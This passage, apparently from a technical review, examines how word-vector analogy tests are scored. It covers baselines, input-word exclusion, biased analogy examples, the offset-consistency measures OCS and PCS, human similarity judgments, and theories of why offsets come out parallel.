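| Context window | 3CosAdd | Lead over Ignore-a | Lead over Only-b | Only-b accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
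| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The vectors with the lowest accuracy had the largest lead over the baselines, so they provided the most evidence for consistent offsets. A researcher who compared only accuracy would have missed this. Ignore-a did better than Only-b in ten of the 14 categories, which suggests that a* helps by indicating the kind of word to look for. In Athens : Greece :: Oslo : ?, a word close to both Greece and Oslo is quite likely to be Norway, even without subtracting Athens.

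The reversal test swaps the words in each pair, so debug : debugging :: scream : ? becomes debugging : debug :: screaming : ?. Only the sign of the offset changes, so accuracy would stay the same if the method measured only how consistent the offsets are. Accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. It fell from 0.69 to 0.17 on questions about American cities and their states, and from 0.90 to 0.53 on questions about well-known capitals.

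The computed point misses its target by the same distance in both directions. In the original direction, it misses b* by the vector (a* − a) − (b* − b), and in the reversed direction, it misses b by the same vector with the opposite sign. A change in accuracy therefore has to come mainly from the words that surround the target. For example, a point near Stockton has Fresno, Sacramento and other Californian cities close by, while a point near California has few other words nearby. Linzen attributed the drop for the American cities to many cities sharing one state, which makes their offsets unlikely to be the same. But this explanation does not cover the capitals, because each country has only one. Across categories, the change in 3CosAdd's accuracy after reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change in Only-b's accuracy, although Only-b never uses the offset.

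Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, set a harder baseline and applied it to far more relations. They pooled 152,251 questions in 147 categories from the Google, MSR, SemEval and BATS sets, and used CBOW vectors trained on Wikipedia. They scored answers by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct word comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, rather than counting only exact answers. Their baseline is the rank of b* among the neighbours of a* or of b, whichever is better. Choosing the better rank requires knowing the answer, so the baseline cannot serve as a method for solving analogies, but it makes any gain by 3CosAdd harder to dismiss. For 16–18% of the questions, a* was the better starting point, as in banana : yellow :: sky : blue, where blue is close to yellow.

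| Group of relations | Categories | Mean gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities, such as capitals and nationalities | 10 | 0.420 |
| Inflection, such as plurals and verb forms | 30 | 0.345 |
| Derivation, such as re- and -ness | 12 | 0.106 |
| Other relations of meaning | 95 | 0.000 |

Scores for Google's well-known capitals rose from 0.200 to 0.950, and for its plurals from 0.711 to 0.841. Among the other relations of meaning, only the male and female pairs, which include king and queen, stood out. Finley and colleagues suggested that 3CosAdd works best when two related words differ in only a few of the words that appear near them. This is true of hot and hotter, which differ mainly in the grammatical words around them, and of male and female terms, which differ in the pronouns that refer to them.

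Baselines of this kind are still in use. Mahajan and colleagues include SimilarToB and SimilarToAny in their comparison of language-model vectors, but in their worked example SimilarToB finds the nearest neighbour of the question's second word, which is a* in the notation used here.

### How far the answer lies from b

Rogers and colleagues grouped the BATS questions into ranges by the cosine between b and b*, and calculated the accuracy within each range. The table shows seven of the ranges, all with the question's own words excluded from the answers.

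| Cosine of b and b* | GloVe, 3CosAdd | Google News, 3CosAdd | GloVe, LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7.1% | 1.7% | 20.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 17.3% | 6.3% | 47.9% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 29.7% | 27.2% | 63.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 56.2% | 57.8% | 76.4% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 77.3% | 78.1% | 85.6% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 85.5% | 83.5% | 88.5% |

Accuracy rises steeply with closeness for every rule they tried, including 3CosMul. They concluded that an analogy score mostly reflects which relations connect neighbouring words in a given set of vectors. No set of vectors can keep every related pair close together, because each word takes part in hundreds of relations. BATS includes both synonyms and antonyms, for example, and a word's nearest neighbour cannot be both.

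The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The closest pairs are largely inflections, such as "follow" and "follows", whose offsets may also be the most regular, so closeness is confounded with type of relation. Some dependence on closeness would also appear even if the parallelogram rule were correct. Fournier and colleagues, following Levy and Goldberg, point out that if Paris and France differed mainly along a "capital of" direction, they would have to be similar in other respects. Distance also doesn't make answers impossible to find, since LRCos finds nearly half of those in the 0.4–0.5 range, where 3CosAdd finds 17.3%.

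An experiment with a fixed target avoids this problem. Rogers and colleagues kept marry : remarry as the second pair and changed the example pair ten times, using acquire : reacquire, tell : retell and so on. The distance from marry to remarry was the same every time. Only apply : reapply gave remarry. The others gave fiancée, betrothed, eloped, marries or marrying, whose cosine similarities were 0.01 to 0.10 higher than that of the correct word. The offsets for "do it again" thus differ enough between verbs to change the answer, even though English marks the relation with the same prefix each time.

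Schluter argued that we should expect this from the way the vectors are made. Training groups words that occur in similar contexts, such as Dane, Frenchman and Spaniard, but that principle doesn't determine their positions within the group. If Dane and Frenchman swapped vectors, the average similarity within the group would stay the same, but the analogy between Danish : Dane and French : Frenchman would fail. For the same reason, Schluter gave little weight to the familiar plots in which parallel lines connect countries with their capitals. These plots reduce the vectors to the two directions in which they vary most. If a plot contains only the two groups, and each forms a cluster, the lines between the clusters will look roughly parallel whether or not the individual pairs match.

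### Biased analogies

Input exclusion has the most serious consequences when a question has no agreed answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" in the title of a 2016 paper on gender bias in word vectors, and "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became a standard example. A search that skips the question's own words can't return "computer programmer" or "doctor" for "woman". Nissim and colleagues repeated the questions on the Google News vectors with and without exclusion.

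| Question | Answer with exclusion | Unrestricted answer |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

3CosAdd and 3CosMul gave the same answers in all six cases. "Nurse" appeared only when the question used "he" and "she". Nissim and colleagues argued that it is unfair to call the vectors biased for not returning "doctor" when the code excludes that answer.

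The unrestricted answers don't show that the vectors are unbiased either. When the question's own words are allowed as answers, 3CosAdd also returns king for man : king :: woman : ?, although the accepted answer is queen. It would probably return doctor for man : doctor :: woman : ? whether or not the vectors were biased, because the offset from man to woman is usually too small to move from one word to another. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, as other methods have shown, but conclude that analogies are probably the wrong tool for finding them.

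Bolukbasi and colleagues also used their own formula, which looks for a word x such that the direction from x to "doctor" matches the direction from "woman" to "man". The distance between x and "doctor" can be at most a threshold, which they set at 1. Even when the question's words are allowed as answers, this formula almost never returns "doctor", because an offset of zero gets a score of zero. Its answers depend heavily on the settings. With the threshold at 1, Nissim and colleagues got "nurse" from the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" from the 50,000 most frequent (the original setting), and "gynecologist" from the 100,000 most frequent. With a threshold of 0.8 and the smallest vocabulary, they got "doctors".

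Which answers researchers print also matters. Nissim and colleagues re-examined analogies about race and religion from three successive versions of a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally asked the questions the wrong way round and still found answers that looked biased. For five of the six analogies in the second version, one of the question's own words would have ranked above the printed answer if the program had not excluded it. In the third version, one printed answer ranked 7,172nd on average on the program's list. Printing the first few answers to each question would have revealed this.

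### In defence of exclusion

Linzen raised the objection that people also rule out the words in the question, and agreed that anyone who understands the task would probably do so. But he replied that building the rule into the program makes its success hard to interpret as evidence about the geometry of the vectors. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what the test is for. Exclusion is sensible background knowledge if the aim is to complete analogies, but if the aim is to find out whether adding an offset leads from one word to another, exclusion hides the fact that it usually doesn't.

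Excluding the question's own words also causes mistakes that a person would not make. The program can't complete snow : white :: sugar : white, because white is already in the question. Rogers and colleagues found that GloVe's accuracy was 10.0% on BATS questions where a* and b* had a cosine above 0.9, which include questions where they are the same word, compared with 61.6% where the cosine was between 0.6 and 0.7. The questions above 0.9 made up only 0.6% of the total. Nissim and colleagues also cite verbs such as split, whose past tense is identical, and places such as Singapore, which is its own capital.

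A stronger defence is that exclusion does no harm if the baseline follows the same rule. Only-b excludes the same three words, so it benefits from exclusion too, and any lead over it must come from a and a*. 3CosAdd led Only-b by 0.33 to 0.42 in Linzen's three sets of vectors and beat the baselines in every category. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) takes that consistent lead as support for the vector offset. It also cites a correlation between success on an analogy and success on its reverse, but the 0.72 that Linzen reported is the correlation between the effect of reversal on 3CosAdd and its effect on Only-b, which supports the view that neighbourhoods matter.

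The lead over the baselines is real, but it doesn't prove that the offsets are parallel. In the sum of similarities, a and a* can improve the ranking just by favouring words of the right kind and penalising words of the wrong kind. The lead over Ignore-a, at 0.26 to 0.41, shows that subtracting a helps, but it could do so by pushing cities down the list when the answer is a country.

Another way to make the test fairer is to choose the candidates instead of excluding some of them. *Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) does this for analogies between whole sentences that involve negation or entailment (one sentence following from another). The candidates are the correct sentence and altered copies of it, for instance with "not" inserted or with words deleted or reordered. All of them resemble b, so resemblance to b alone does not identify the answer.

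Related offsets can still fail the unrestricted test. If directions were spread evenly in 300 dimensions, the cosine between two random ones would typically be within about 0.06 of zero. Offsets 75 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.26, more than four times that, yet b would still outrank b*. Fournier and colleagues therefore rejected both the standard and the unrestricted test, and compared the offsets of true pairs directly with those of wrongly matched pairs.

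## Whether the offsets are parallel

The case that Fournier and colleagues make for comparing offsets directly starts from the score that the correct answer receives under 3CosAdd. Write o_a for a* − a and o_b for b* − b, and leave out the division by vector lengths. Then

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The term b · b* measures how similar the two words of the target pair are, for example France and Paris. The term o_a · o_b measures whether the two offsets agree, as they should under the parallelogram rule. The remaining term, o_a · b, does not involve the answer. Fournier and colleagues averaged each term over the questions in each of the 40 BATS relations, using the Google News vectors. Similarity within the target pair was the largest term. Agreement between the offsets was positive in every relation but almost always smaller, so the quantity of interest makes up only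 a small part of the score.

### Classes of words and pairs of words

Comparing the offsets directly is still not enough. Schluter saw the problem in plots of countries and capitals. If each group forms a cluster, the offsets look alike whether or not Paris's position among the capitals matches France's among the countries.

An invented two-dimensional example shows the difference. France is at (0, 1) and China is at (0, −1) in each of three arrangements of the capitals. The true offsets are France to Paris and China to Beijing, and the wrong ones are France to Beijing and China to Paris.

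| Paris | Beijing | Cosine between the true offsets | Cosine between the wrong offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| (10, −1) | (10, 1) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1.00 | −0.60 |

With Paris at (10, −1), the true offsets are nearly parallel, but moving from France in their common direction leads to Beijing. The high cosine is entirely due to the distance between the two groups. Only comparing the two columns shows whether the capitals line up with their own countries.

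Fournier and colleagues therefore defined two measures. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between two offsets from the same relation. If o_i is the offset of pair i, rescaled to length 1, and the relation has N pairs, then

OCS = [ 1 / ( N(N − 1) ) ] Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} o_i · o_j

The pairing consistency score (PCS) compares those cosines with a control. The program keeps the start words of a relation, such as the countries, and shuffles the end words so that no true pair remains. It computes the cosines between all the shuffled offsets, which gives one list of cosines for the true pairs and one for the shuffled pairs. It then calculates the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the true list is higher than one drawn from the shuffled list. The score is the average over 50 shuffles:

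PCS = (1/50) Σ_s AUC( true cosines, cosines of shuffle s )

A PCS of 1 means every true cosine exceeds every shuffled one, and 0.5 means the two lists are indistinguishable. A score below 0.5 means the true offsets are less parallel than the shuffled ones, as in the second row of the invented example.

### True pairs against shuffled pairs

Fournier and colleagues calculated both scores for BATS and for several artificial sets of pairs built to contain no relation. The table gives the average scores for the Google News vectors.

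| Measure and word pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCS, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| OCS, same words wrongly paired | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| OCS, start and end words from different relations in the group | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| OCS, random start words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| OCS, random end words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |
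| PCS, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

When both words of each pair were random, the OCS was 0.000, so the vectors don't produce parallel offsets by accident. But a coherent group of words at either end of the pairs is enough to produce some, which can make the OCS misleading. The encyclopedic relations, such as Athens : Greece and dog : bark, had more concentrated offsets than the derivation group, but their OCS only fell from 0.198 to 0.170 when the words were in the wrong pairs. Their PCS was 0.559, against 0.679 for the derivation group. The PCS of every artificial set was between 0.499 and 0.501.

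A PCS of 0.851 means that the cosine between two true inflection offsets is higher than the cosine between two shuffled ones about 85% of the time. For dictionary relations, such as synonyms and opposites, the figure is 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Fournier and colleagues concluded that word vectors do contain linguistic regularities, but that the standard test measures them badly.

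This is a weaker claim than the parallelogram rule. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) report that the offsets of true pairs are more parallel than those of unmatched pairs, but still tend to be closer to orthogonal (at right angles) than to parallel. The average cosines in the table, 0.295, 0.198, 0.156 and 0.031, correspond to angles of about 73, 79, 81 and 88 degrees. Even the inflections are far from 45 degrees (a cosine of 0.71), the halfway point between parallel and orthogonal.

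Averaging over many pairs makes a relation look more regular than this. Fournier and colleagues show that the average cosine between the offsets and their own mean direction is

√( 1/N + OCS · (N − 1)/N )

With 50 pairs whose offsets have nothing in common, the average cosine similarity between each offset and the mean offset is still 0.14, because each offset is part of the mean. With an OCS of 0.295, it is 0.56, so comparing pairs with their average shows almost twice the agreement that any two pairs typically have with each other.

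The PCS also does not fully separate parallel offsets from similarity within pairs. A shuffled pair such as walk and jumped differs in verb meaning as well as tense, and the difference in meaning turns its offset away from the common direction. The more similar the words within each true pair are, the greater the true pairs' advantage over the shuffled ones. Fournier and colleagues found higher PCS values for relations with greater similarity within pairs.

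### Accuracy and consistency disagree

The two kinds of measure rank sets of vectors differently. Fournier and colleagues compared several sets, including Numberbatch, which combines text statistics with a database of general knowledge, and the static token embeddings of BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers. The accuracies in the table are for 3CosAdd, with the question's own words excluded from the possible answers.

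| Vectors | Inflection, accuracy | Inflection, PCS | Derivation, accuracy | Derivation, PCS | Encyclopedic, accuracy | Encyclopedic, PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 68.6% | 0.851 | 15.8% | 0.679 | 19.8% | 0.559 |
| GloVe | 64.5% | 0.860 | 16.7% | 0.710 | 28.1% | 0.623 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0% | 0.924 | 6.0% | 0.805 | 5.6% | 0.674 |
| BERT tokens | 56.8% | 0.821 | 28.8% | 0.632 | 4.1% | 0.569 |
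| GPT-2 tokens | 11.9% | 0.651 | 35.9% | 0.732 | 1.4% | 0.513 |

Numberbatch has the most consistent offsets in all three groups, meaning that its true pairs stand out most clearly from wrong ones, but its accuracy on inflection is about half that of the Google News vectors. Choosing vectors by analogy accuracy would therefore have ruled it out. GloVe is more accurate on encyclopedic questions than on derivation, although its PCS is lower on the encyclopedic questions. Fournier and colleagues attribute this to words of one kind clustering together.

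The last two rows cover a transformer's vectors before any layer has processed them. Their offsets, measured by PCS, range from clearly consistent for BERT's inflections to almost chance level for GPT-2's encyclopedic relations. These values are not evidence about hidden states in later layers.

### Which relations fail

Gladkova and colleagues found that GloVe's accuracy dropped from 80.4% on the Google set to 28.5% on BATS. Drozd and colleagues trained a second GloVe model on the same text, with a smaller context window and fewer passes over the data, and found nearly the same drop, from 79.6% to 28.1%.

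Gladkova and colleagues gave exact scores for each relation for another set of vectors, a 1,000-dimensional compression of a PMI table, which averaged 22.1%. They report that GloVe has the same overall pattern of easy and difficult relations. The scores with a context window of three words included the following.

| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | Greece and Athens | 77% |
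| Noun and plural | student : students | 71% |
| Verb and -ing form | follow : following | 71% |
| Two-way opposites | up : down | 33% |
| Thing and colour | blood : red | 18% |
| Part and whole | car : engine | 3% |
| Animal and sound | dog : bark | 3% |
| Animal and young | cat : kitten | 2% |
| Verb and -er noun | provide : provider | 2% |
| Noun and -less adjective | life : lifeless | 0% |
| Member and group | player : team | 0% |
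| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0% |

Some of these zeros might disappear with other settings. In pilot experiments, changing one parameter of the compression raised or lowered the accuracy of individual relations by 40–50%. The choice of rule also matters. LRCos, which combines a classifier with similarity to b, recovered many of the derivations. Accuracy on dictionary relations stayed low, however. Drozd and colleagues tried five rules on three sets of vectors, and the best combination reached 18.0% on that group.

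### Relations that no single offset can represent

Better vectors could raise many of these scores, but simple algebra shows that the parallelogram rule cannot capture some relations, whatever the training method.

In a many-to-one relation, different inputs share an answer. Blood and cherry both have the colour red. If one offset d leads from each thing to its colour, then

red − blood = d and red − cherry = d, so blood = cherry

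If the offset from a thing to its colour were always the same, all red things would need the same vector, so blood and cherries would be indistinguishable. The reverse relation, from a colour to the things that have it, also fails, because adding a fixed offset to the vector for red gives a single point, which cannot match the different vectors of several words.

The conclusion is weaker if the offsets only have to be approximately equal. The d with the smallest squared error is red minus the average of all the red things, and each red thing then misses the target by its own distance from that average. With two inputs, any d misses for at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. The answer may still be right, because red only has to be the nearest candidate. The rule therefore works for many-to-one relations to the extent that the inputs are already close together. A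 matrix that multiplies b before the addition avoids the problem, because it can discard the differences between blood and cherry.

Pairs that share an answer also distort the measurements. Suppose the vectors for red, blood and cherry have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The offsets red − blood and red − cherry have a dot product of 1 and lengths of √2, so their cosine is ½, although no two of the words are similar. Any start words with vectors arranged this way would give the same figure, which is higher than the average for real inflections. Several encyclopedic relations in BATS, such as countries and their languages or people and their nationalities, have answers that repeat. This is probably one reason why the encyclopedic group's OCS was 0.204 with random start words, slightly above the 0.198 for the true pairs.

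Excluding the input words also rules out the correct answer when it repeats an input, as in snow : white :: sugar : white. In the comparison by Fournier and colleagues, four of the six sets of vectors were more accurate on encyclopedic analogies without exclusion than with it. BERT's token vectors, for example, scored 7.3% without it and 4.1% with it.

A symmetric relation holds in both directions: up is the opposite of down, and down is the opposite of up. If the same offset d has to work both ways, then

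down − up = d and up − down = d, so d = −d, and d = 0

If the offset d were zero, the two opposites would have the same vector. Averaging over examples doesn't help, because a list that contains each pair in both orders has an average offset of exactly zero. Adding this to b changes nothing, so once the input words are excluded, the program returns the nearest neighbour of b, just like the Only-b baseline. Synonyms have the same problem because they are also symmetric.

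Yet up : down is the easiest of the ten dictionary relations in the results of Gladkova and colleagues. This is probably because up and down occur in nearly the same sentences, so their vectors are close and either word is a good guess for a near neighbour of the other. BATS also lists each relation in only one direction. If a list always put the positive word first, its pairs could share a consistent offset from positive to negative, but that offset would reflect the order of the list, and adding it to "bad" would not give "good".

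Transitive relations, such as "is a kind of", rule out a single nonzero offset but allow a shared direction. If the offsets from dog to mammal and from mammal to animal are both d, the offset from dog to animal is 2d. But a dog is also a kind of animal, so that offset should be d as well, which again requires d = 0. If only the direction has to match, the offset can be 2d. Symmetric relations don't allow even a shared direction, because the offsets from up to down and from down to up point in opposite directions. Many-to-one relations allow one only if blood, cherry and every other red thing lie on a single line that ends at red.

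### Human judgments of analogies

Analogy rules can also be tested against people's answers instead of an answer key. Peterson and colleagues collected about 30 completions for each of several hundred questions such as answer : riddle :: key : ?, then ranked the vocabulary by each rule to see how high it placed those completions. A simple rule, similarity to b alone, fit the full range of answers best. Where it and the parallelogram ranked an answer differently, similarity to b ranked the answer higher in 53.9% of cases with the Google News vectors and 56.8% with GloVe. Sadler and Shoben's nearest-neighbour rule did no better than the parallelogram with the Google News vectors and came between the other two with GloVe, although the paper's introduction credits it with the better fit.

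The lead is small, and people in a hurry may write down any word related to b. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues had asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how similar the relations in two word pairs were, in an experiment that the later paper also reports. After excluding inattentive participants, they had ratings from 665 people on 6,200 comparisons drawn from ten types of relation. Pairs from the same narrow relation averaged 5.01, and pairs from different types averaged 2.70. Chen and colleagues then correlated the ratings with the cosine between the two offsets.

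The fit varied widely between types. It was best for an agent and an instrument, as in farmer : tractor. It failed completely for similar words such as car : auto, for contrasts such as old : young, and for things paired with a quality that they lack, such as harmony : discordant. The first two are the symmetric relations that the algebra rules out. Disagreement between the raters did not explain the variation. A measure that also included the lengths of the offsets did very well on relations of place and time, such as bookshelf : books. It did better than the first measure on contrasts and missing qualities, but still poorly. Chen and colleagues suggested that the offset's shortness is more informative than its direction for similar words, which makes sense because synonyms should be close together.

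Two further experiments tested properties that any measure of distance must have. The first tested symmetry, which cosine has because the cosine between two offsets is the same in either order. Over a thousand participants rated 500 randomly selected comparisons, with some people seeing each comparison in one order and others seeing it in the reverse. The order made a significant difference in 75 comparisons (77 in the 2017 paper), compared with about 25 expected by chance. People rated angry : smile followed by exhausted : run 4.76 on average, but only 2.36 in the opposite order. Chen and colleagues suggest that readers who start with angry : smile think of something an angry person doesn't want to do, which also fits exhausted : run. Readers who start with exhausted : run may think of running as the cause of exhaustion, and smiling doesn't make people angry.

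The other property is the triangle inequality, which means that if x is near y and y is near z, x cannot be very far from z. The researchers made up twelve triads of word pairs and asked people to rate analogies between two pairs in a triad from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). Each person saw only one of the three possible analogies from any triad. The average ratings for one triad were as follows.

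| Analogy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| nurse : patient and mother : baby | 5.55 |
| mother : baby and frog : tadpole | 6.35 |
| nurse : patient and frog : tadpole | 2.45 |

Mother : baby is similar to one pair because both involve caring and to the other because both involve parenthood, but those two pairs have little in common with each other. To test for a violation of the triangle inequality, Peterson and colleagues rescaled the similarity ratings to between 0 and 1 and assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance. Under that assumption, the lowest similarity in a triad must be at least the product of the other two. In this triad the product is 0.76 × 0.89 = 0.68, but the lowest similarity is 0.24. Nine of the twelve triads showed statistically reliable violations.

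The evidence from order is stronger than the evidence from the triangle test. Cosine similarity is the same whichever offset comes first, so rescaling the ratings cannot reconcile it with ratings that change with order. The 500 comparisons were also selected at random, whereas the researchers chose the twelve triads for the triangle test because they expected violations. The triangle result therefore shows that violations exist but not how common they are. The test also assumes that a perfect rating means a distance of zero, but in practice offsets of the same relation are much farther apart. If offsets A and B have a cosine of 0.3, they are about 73 degrees apart, and if B and C are equally far apart, A and C can be up to 145 degrees apart. The geometry could therefore allow a low rating for nurse : patient and frog : tadpole. The vectors still did not predict it, since Chen and colleagues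 found no significant difference in offset similarity between the analogies that people rated highly and those they rated poorly.

Chen and colleagues concluded that better embeddings could not remove these violations. Peterson and colleagues attributed the problem to giving each word one fixed vector. Each word pair then has only one difference vector, which cannot represent both caring and parenthood as relations between mother and baby. They were more cautious than Chen and colleagues, and left open the possibility that a parallelogram model would work with word vectors that change with context, as a transformer's hidden states do.

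## Why training produces parallel offsets at all

The offsets of true pairs are more parallel than those of wrongly matched pairs, most clearly for inflections. Even this weak pattern needs an explanation, because skip-gram training only adjusts the scores of single words and their neighbours and never compares one word pair with another. Most explanations start from the table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values that the vectors compress and work out when four of its rows form a parallelogram.

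### Equal ratios

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, trace the usual starting point to theoretical work from the late 2010s. It is a claim about ratios, which should hold at least approximately for every word x:

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) = p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

Here p(x | king) is the probability that a word near king is x. The invented figures below, in occurrences per 10,000 nearby words, satisfy the condition exactly.

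| Nearby word | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 40 | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| she | 10 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

"He" is four times as common near man as near woman, and four times as common near king as near queen. The queen column therefore follows from the other three: multiply king by woman and divide by man. Taking logarithms turns this into addition and subtraction. Since PMI(w, x) = log [ p(x | w) / p(x) ], the term p(x) cancels, which leaves

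PMI(king, x) − PMI(man, x) + PMI(woman, x) = PMI(queen, x)

If this holds for every x, the four rows of the table form an exact parallelogram. The constant log k that negative sampling subtracts from each value cancels out. Compressing the rows to 300 dimensions preserves the parallelogram if the compression is linear, meaning that compressing a sum gives the sum of the compressed rows.

The algebra is sound, but rows that form an exact parallelogram also satisfy the ratio condition, so the condition only restates the parallelogram rule in terms of probabilities. That leaves unexplained why the ratios should agree. They don't agree for every word. For example, "bee" appears near "queen" far more often than near "king", with no matching difference between "woman" and "man".

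### Paraphrases and their errors

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, tried to derive the parallelogram from meaning. In their terms, king paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words around "king" have the same distribution as the words found where "man" and "royal" occur together. Sets can also paraphrase each other, and the analogy becomes the claim that {king, woman} and {queen, man} keep the same company. Applying Bayes' rule to the PMI values gives, for every context word c,

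PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − σ′(c) − (τ − τ′)

The extra terms are errors:

- ρ(c) = log [ p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman) ], the paraphrase error, which is zero if both pairs have the same words around them
- σ(c) = log [ p(king, woman | c) / ( p(king | c) · p(woman | c) ) ], which measures how far king and woman depend on each other near c, and σ′(c), the same quantity for queen and man
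- τ = log [ p(king, woman) / ( p(king) · p(woman) ) ], the dependence without regard to c, and τ′, the same for queen and man

The parallelogram holds if the paraphrase error is small and the dependence terms cancel. Allen and Hospedales argued that these terms can cancel because they come in pairs of the same form. The two also assumed that the corpus and context window are large enough for the relevant words to occur together, and that training compresses the table roughly linearly. The second assumption holds exactly for a least-squares fit, but they did not prove it for word2vec.

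The equation holds for any four words, related or not. The explanation therefore depends on the paraphrase error being small for real analogies, and the theory partly assumes this in its definition of an analogy. Allen and Hospedales define "a is to a* as b is to b*" to mean that adding and removing the same context words turns a into a* and b into b*. They illustrate the result with king and queen, where the total error is smaller for queen than for any other candidate. This only restates that queen is the nearest word, because the total error is the gap between the computed point and the candidate's vector.

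Fournier and Dunbar measured the paraphrase error. They trained 500-dimensional skip-gram vectors on text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, and first checked the assumption that these vectors are linear compressions of PMI rows. For the 10,000 most frequent words, the learned vector and a linear compression of the word's PMI row had an average correlation of 0.64, which they accepted might be linear enough.

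The paraphrases were a bigger problem. Only 16% of the word pairs that the theory needs for the BATS analogies, such as king and woman, ever occurred within five words of each other. Yet vectors trained on the same text with the same window performed about as well on BATS as one would expect. For the pairs that did occur together, such as {king, woman}, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all of the roughly 100 million pairs of frequent words by paraphrase error. If the theory were right, {queen, man} should rank near the top for {king, woman}. The average rank of the expected pair ranged from 727,000th to about 52 millionth, depending on the relation. The error also varied fairly little, from 97 to 229 in 29 of the 30 relations measured, although analogy accuracy differs greatly between relations.

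The ranking is a harsh test, because three-word counts from a corpus this small are very noisy, and Allen and Hospedales had assumed a corpus large enough to avoid the problem. A simpler objection applies to a corpus of any size. Skip-gram uses only two-word counts, while ρ, σ and τ all contain the probability of two question words occurring together. Those probabilities cancel in the total error, which depends only on the four PMI rows. A parallelogram therefore doesn't require a small paraphrase error, because the dependence terms can offset a large one. The decomposition is correct, but it doesn't explain why the total is small.

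Allen later extended the account to knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland". *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* sorts relations into types and derives a different geometric pattern for each. This is consistent with the algebraic result that no single offset can represent some relations.

### Words as bundles of attributes

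Korchinski and colleagues instead explained the equal ratios using only pairs of words. In their model, a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, coded +1 and −1. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values of every attribute are equally common, agreeing on attribute k multiplies how often two words occur together by 1 + s_k, and disagreeing multiplies it by 1 − s_k. The number s_k, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute. Each entry in the table of ratios, M(i, j) = P(i, j) / ( P(i) · P(j) ), is the product of these factors over all attributes.

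Suppose there are only two attributes, with strength 0.6 for royal and 0.4 for female. Man and queen differ on both, so their ratio is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and its logarithm is −1.43. The full table of logarithms follows.

| Word | Royal | Female | with man | with woman | with king | with queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | −1 | 0.81 | −0.04 | −0.58 | −1.43 |
| woman | −1 | +1 | −0.04 | 0.81 | −1.43 | −0.58 |
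| king | +1 | −1 | −0.58 | −1.43 | 0.81 | −0.04 |
| queen | +1 | +1 | −1.43 | −0.58 | −0.04 | 0.81 |

King − man + woman gives (−1.43, −0.58, −0.04, 0.81), which is exactly the row for queen. The offsets from king to queen and from man to woman are both −0.85 in the columns for male words and +0.85 in the columns for female words. Being royal or not contributes the same amount to both words in each pair, so it cancels in the subtraction.

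The logarithm is essential. The attributes multiply their effects on co-occurrence, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In general, the log table is affine in the attributes, which means that a word's row is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute:

log M(i, j) = δ + Σ_k η_k (α_ik + α_jk) + Σ_k γ_k α_ik α_jk

Here α_ik is the value of attribute k for word i, and δ, η_k and γ_k are constants. Analogies hold exactly, however strong the attributes are. Without the logarithm, king − man + woman in the example gives (−0.72, 1.52, 1.92, 1.28), while queen's row is (0.24, 0.56, 0.96, 2.24). The computed point lies slightly closer to king than to queen.

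The model also predicts how many dimensions the vectors need. Korchinski and colleagues build vectors from the table's eigenvectors, the separate patterns that add up to the table, starting with those that account for most of it. In their two-attribute example, the first dimension is constant, the second represents royalty and the third represents gender. With only the first two, man and woman have the same vector, as do king and queen, so the analogy has no unique answer. Adding the third dimension makes the analogy work. With d attributes, the log table has at most d + 1 such patterns. The raw table has many more, including one for the combination of royal and female, and when that pattern is included the four vectors no longer form a parallelogram.

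The ratio condition holds exactly in this model. If two words differ in one attribute, the ratio of their probabilities near x depends only on x's value for that attribute. This replaces one assumption with another, but the new one is easier to check and implies when the rule should fail. A shared offset requires every pair in the relation to differ in the same attributes. Pairs like walk/walked plausibly do, but dog/bark and cat/meow do not.

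### The checks on Wikipedia

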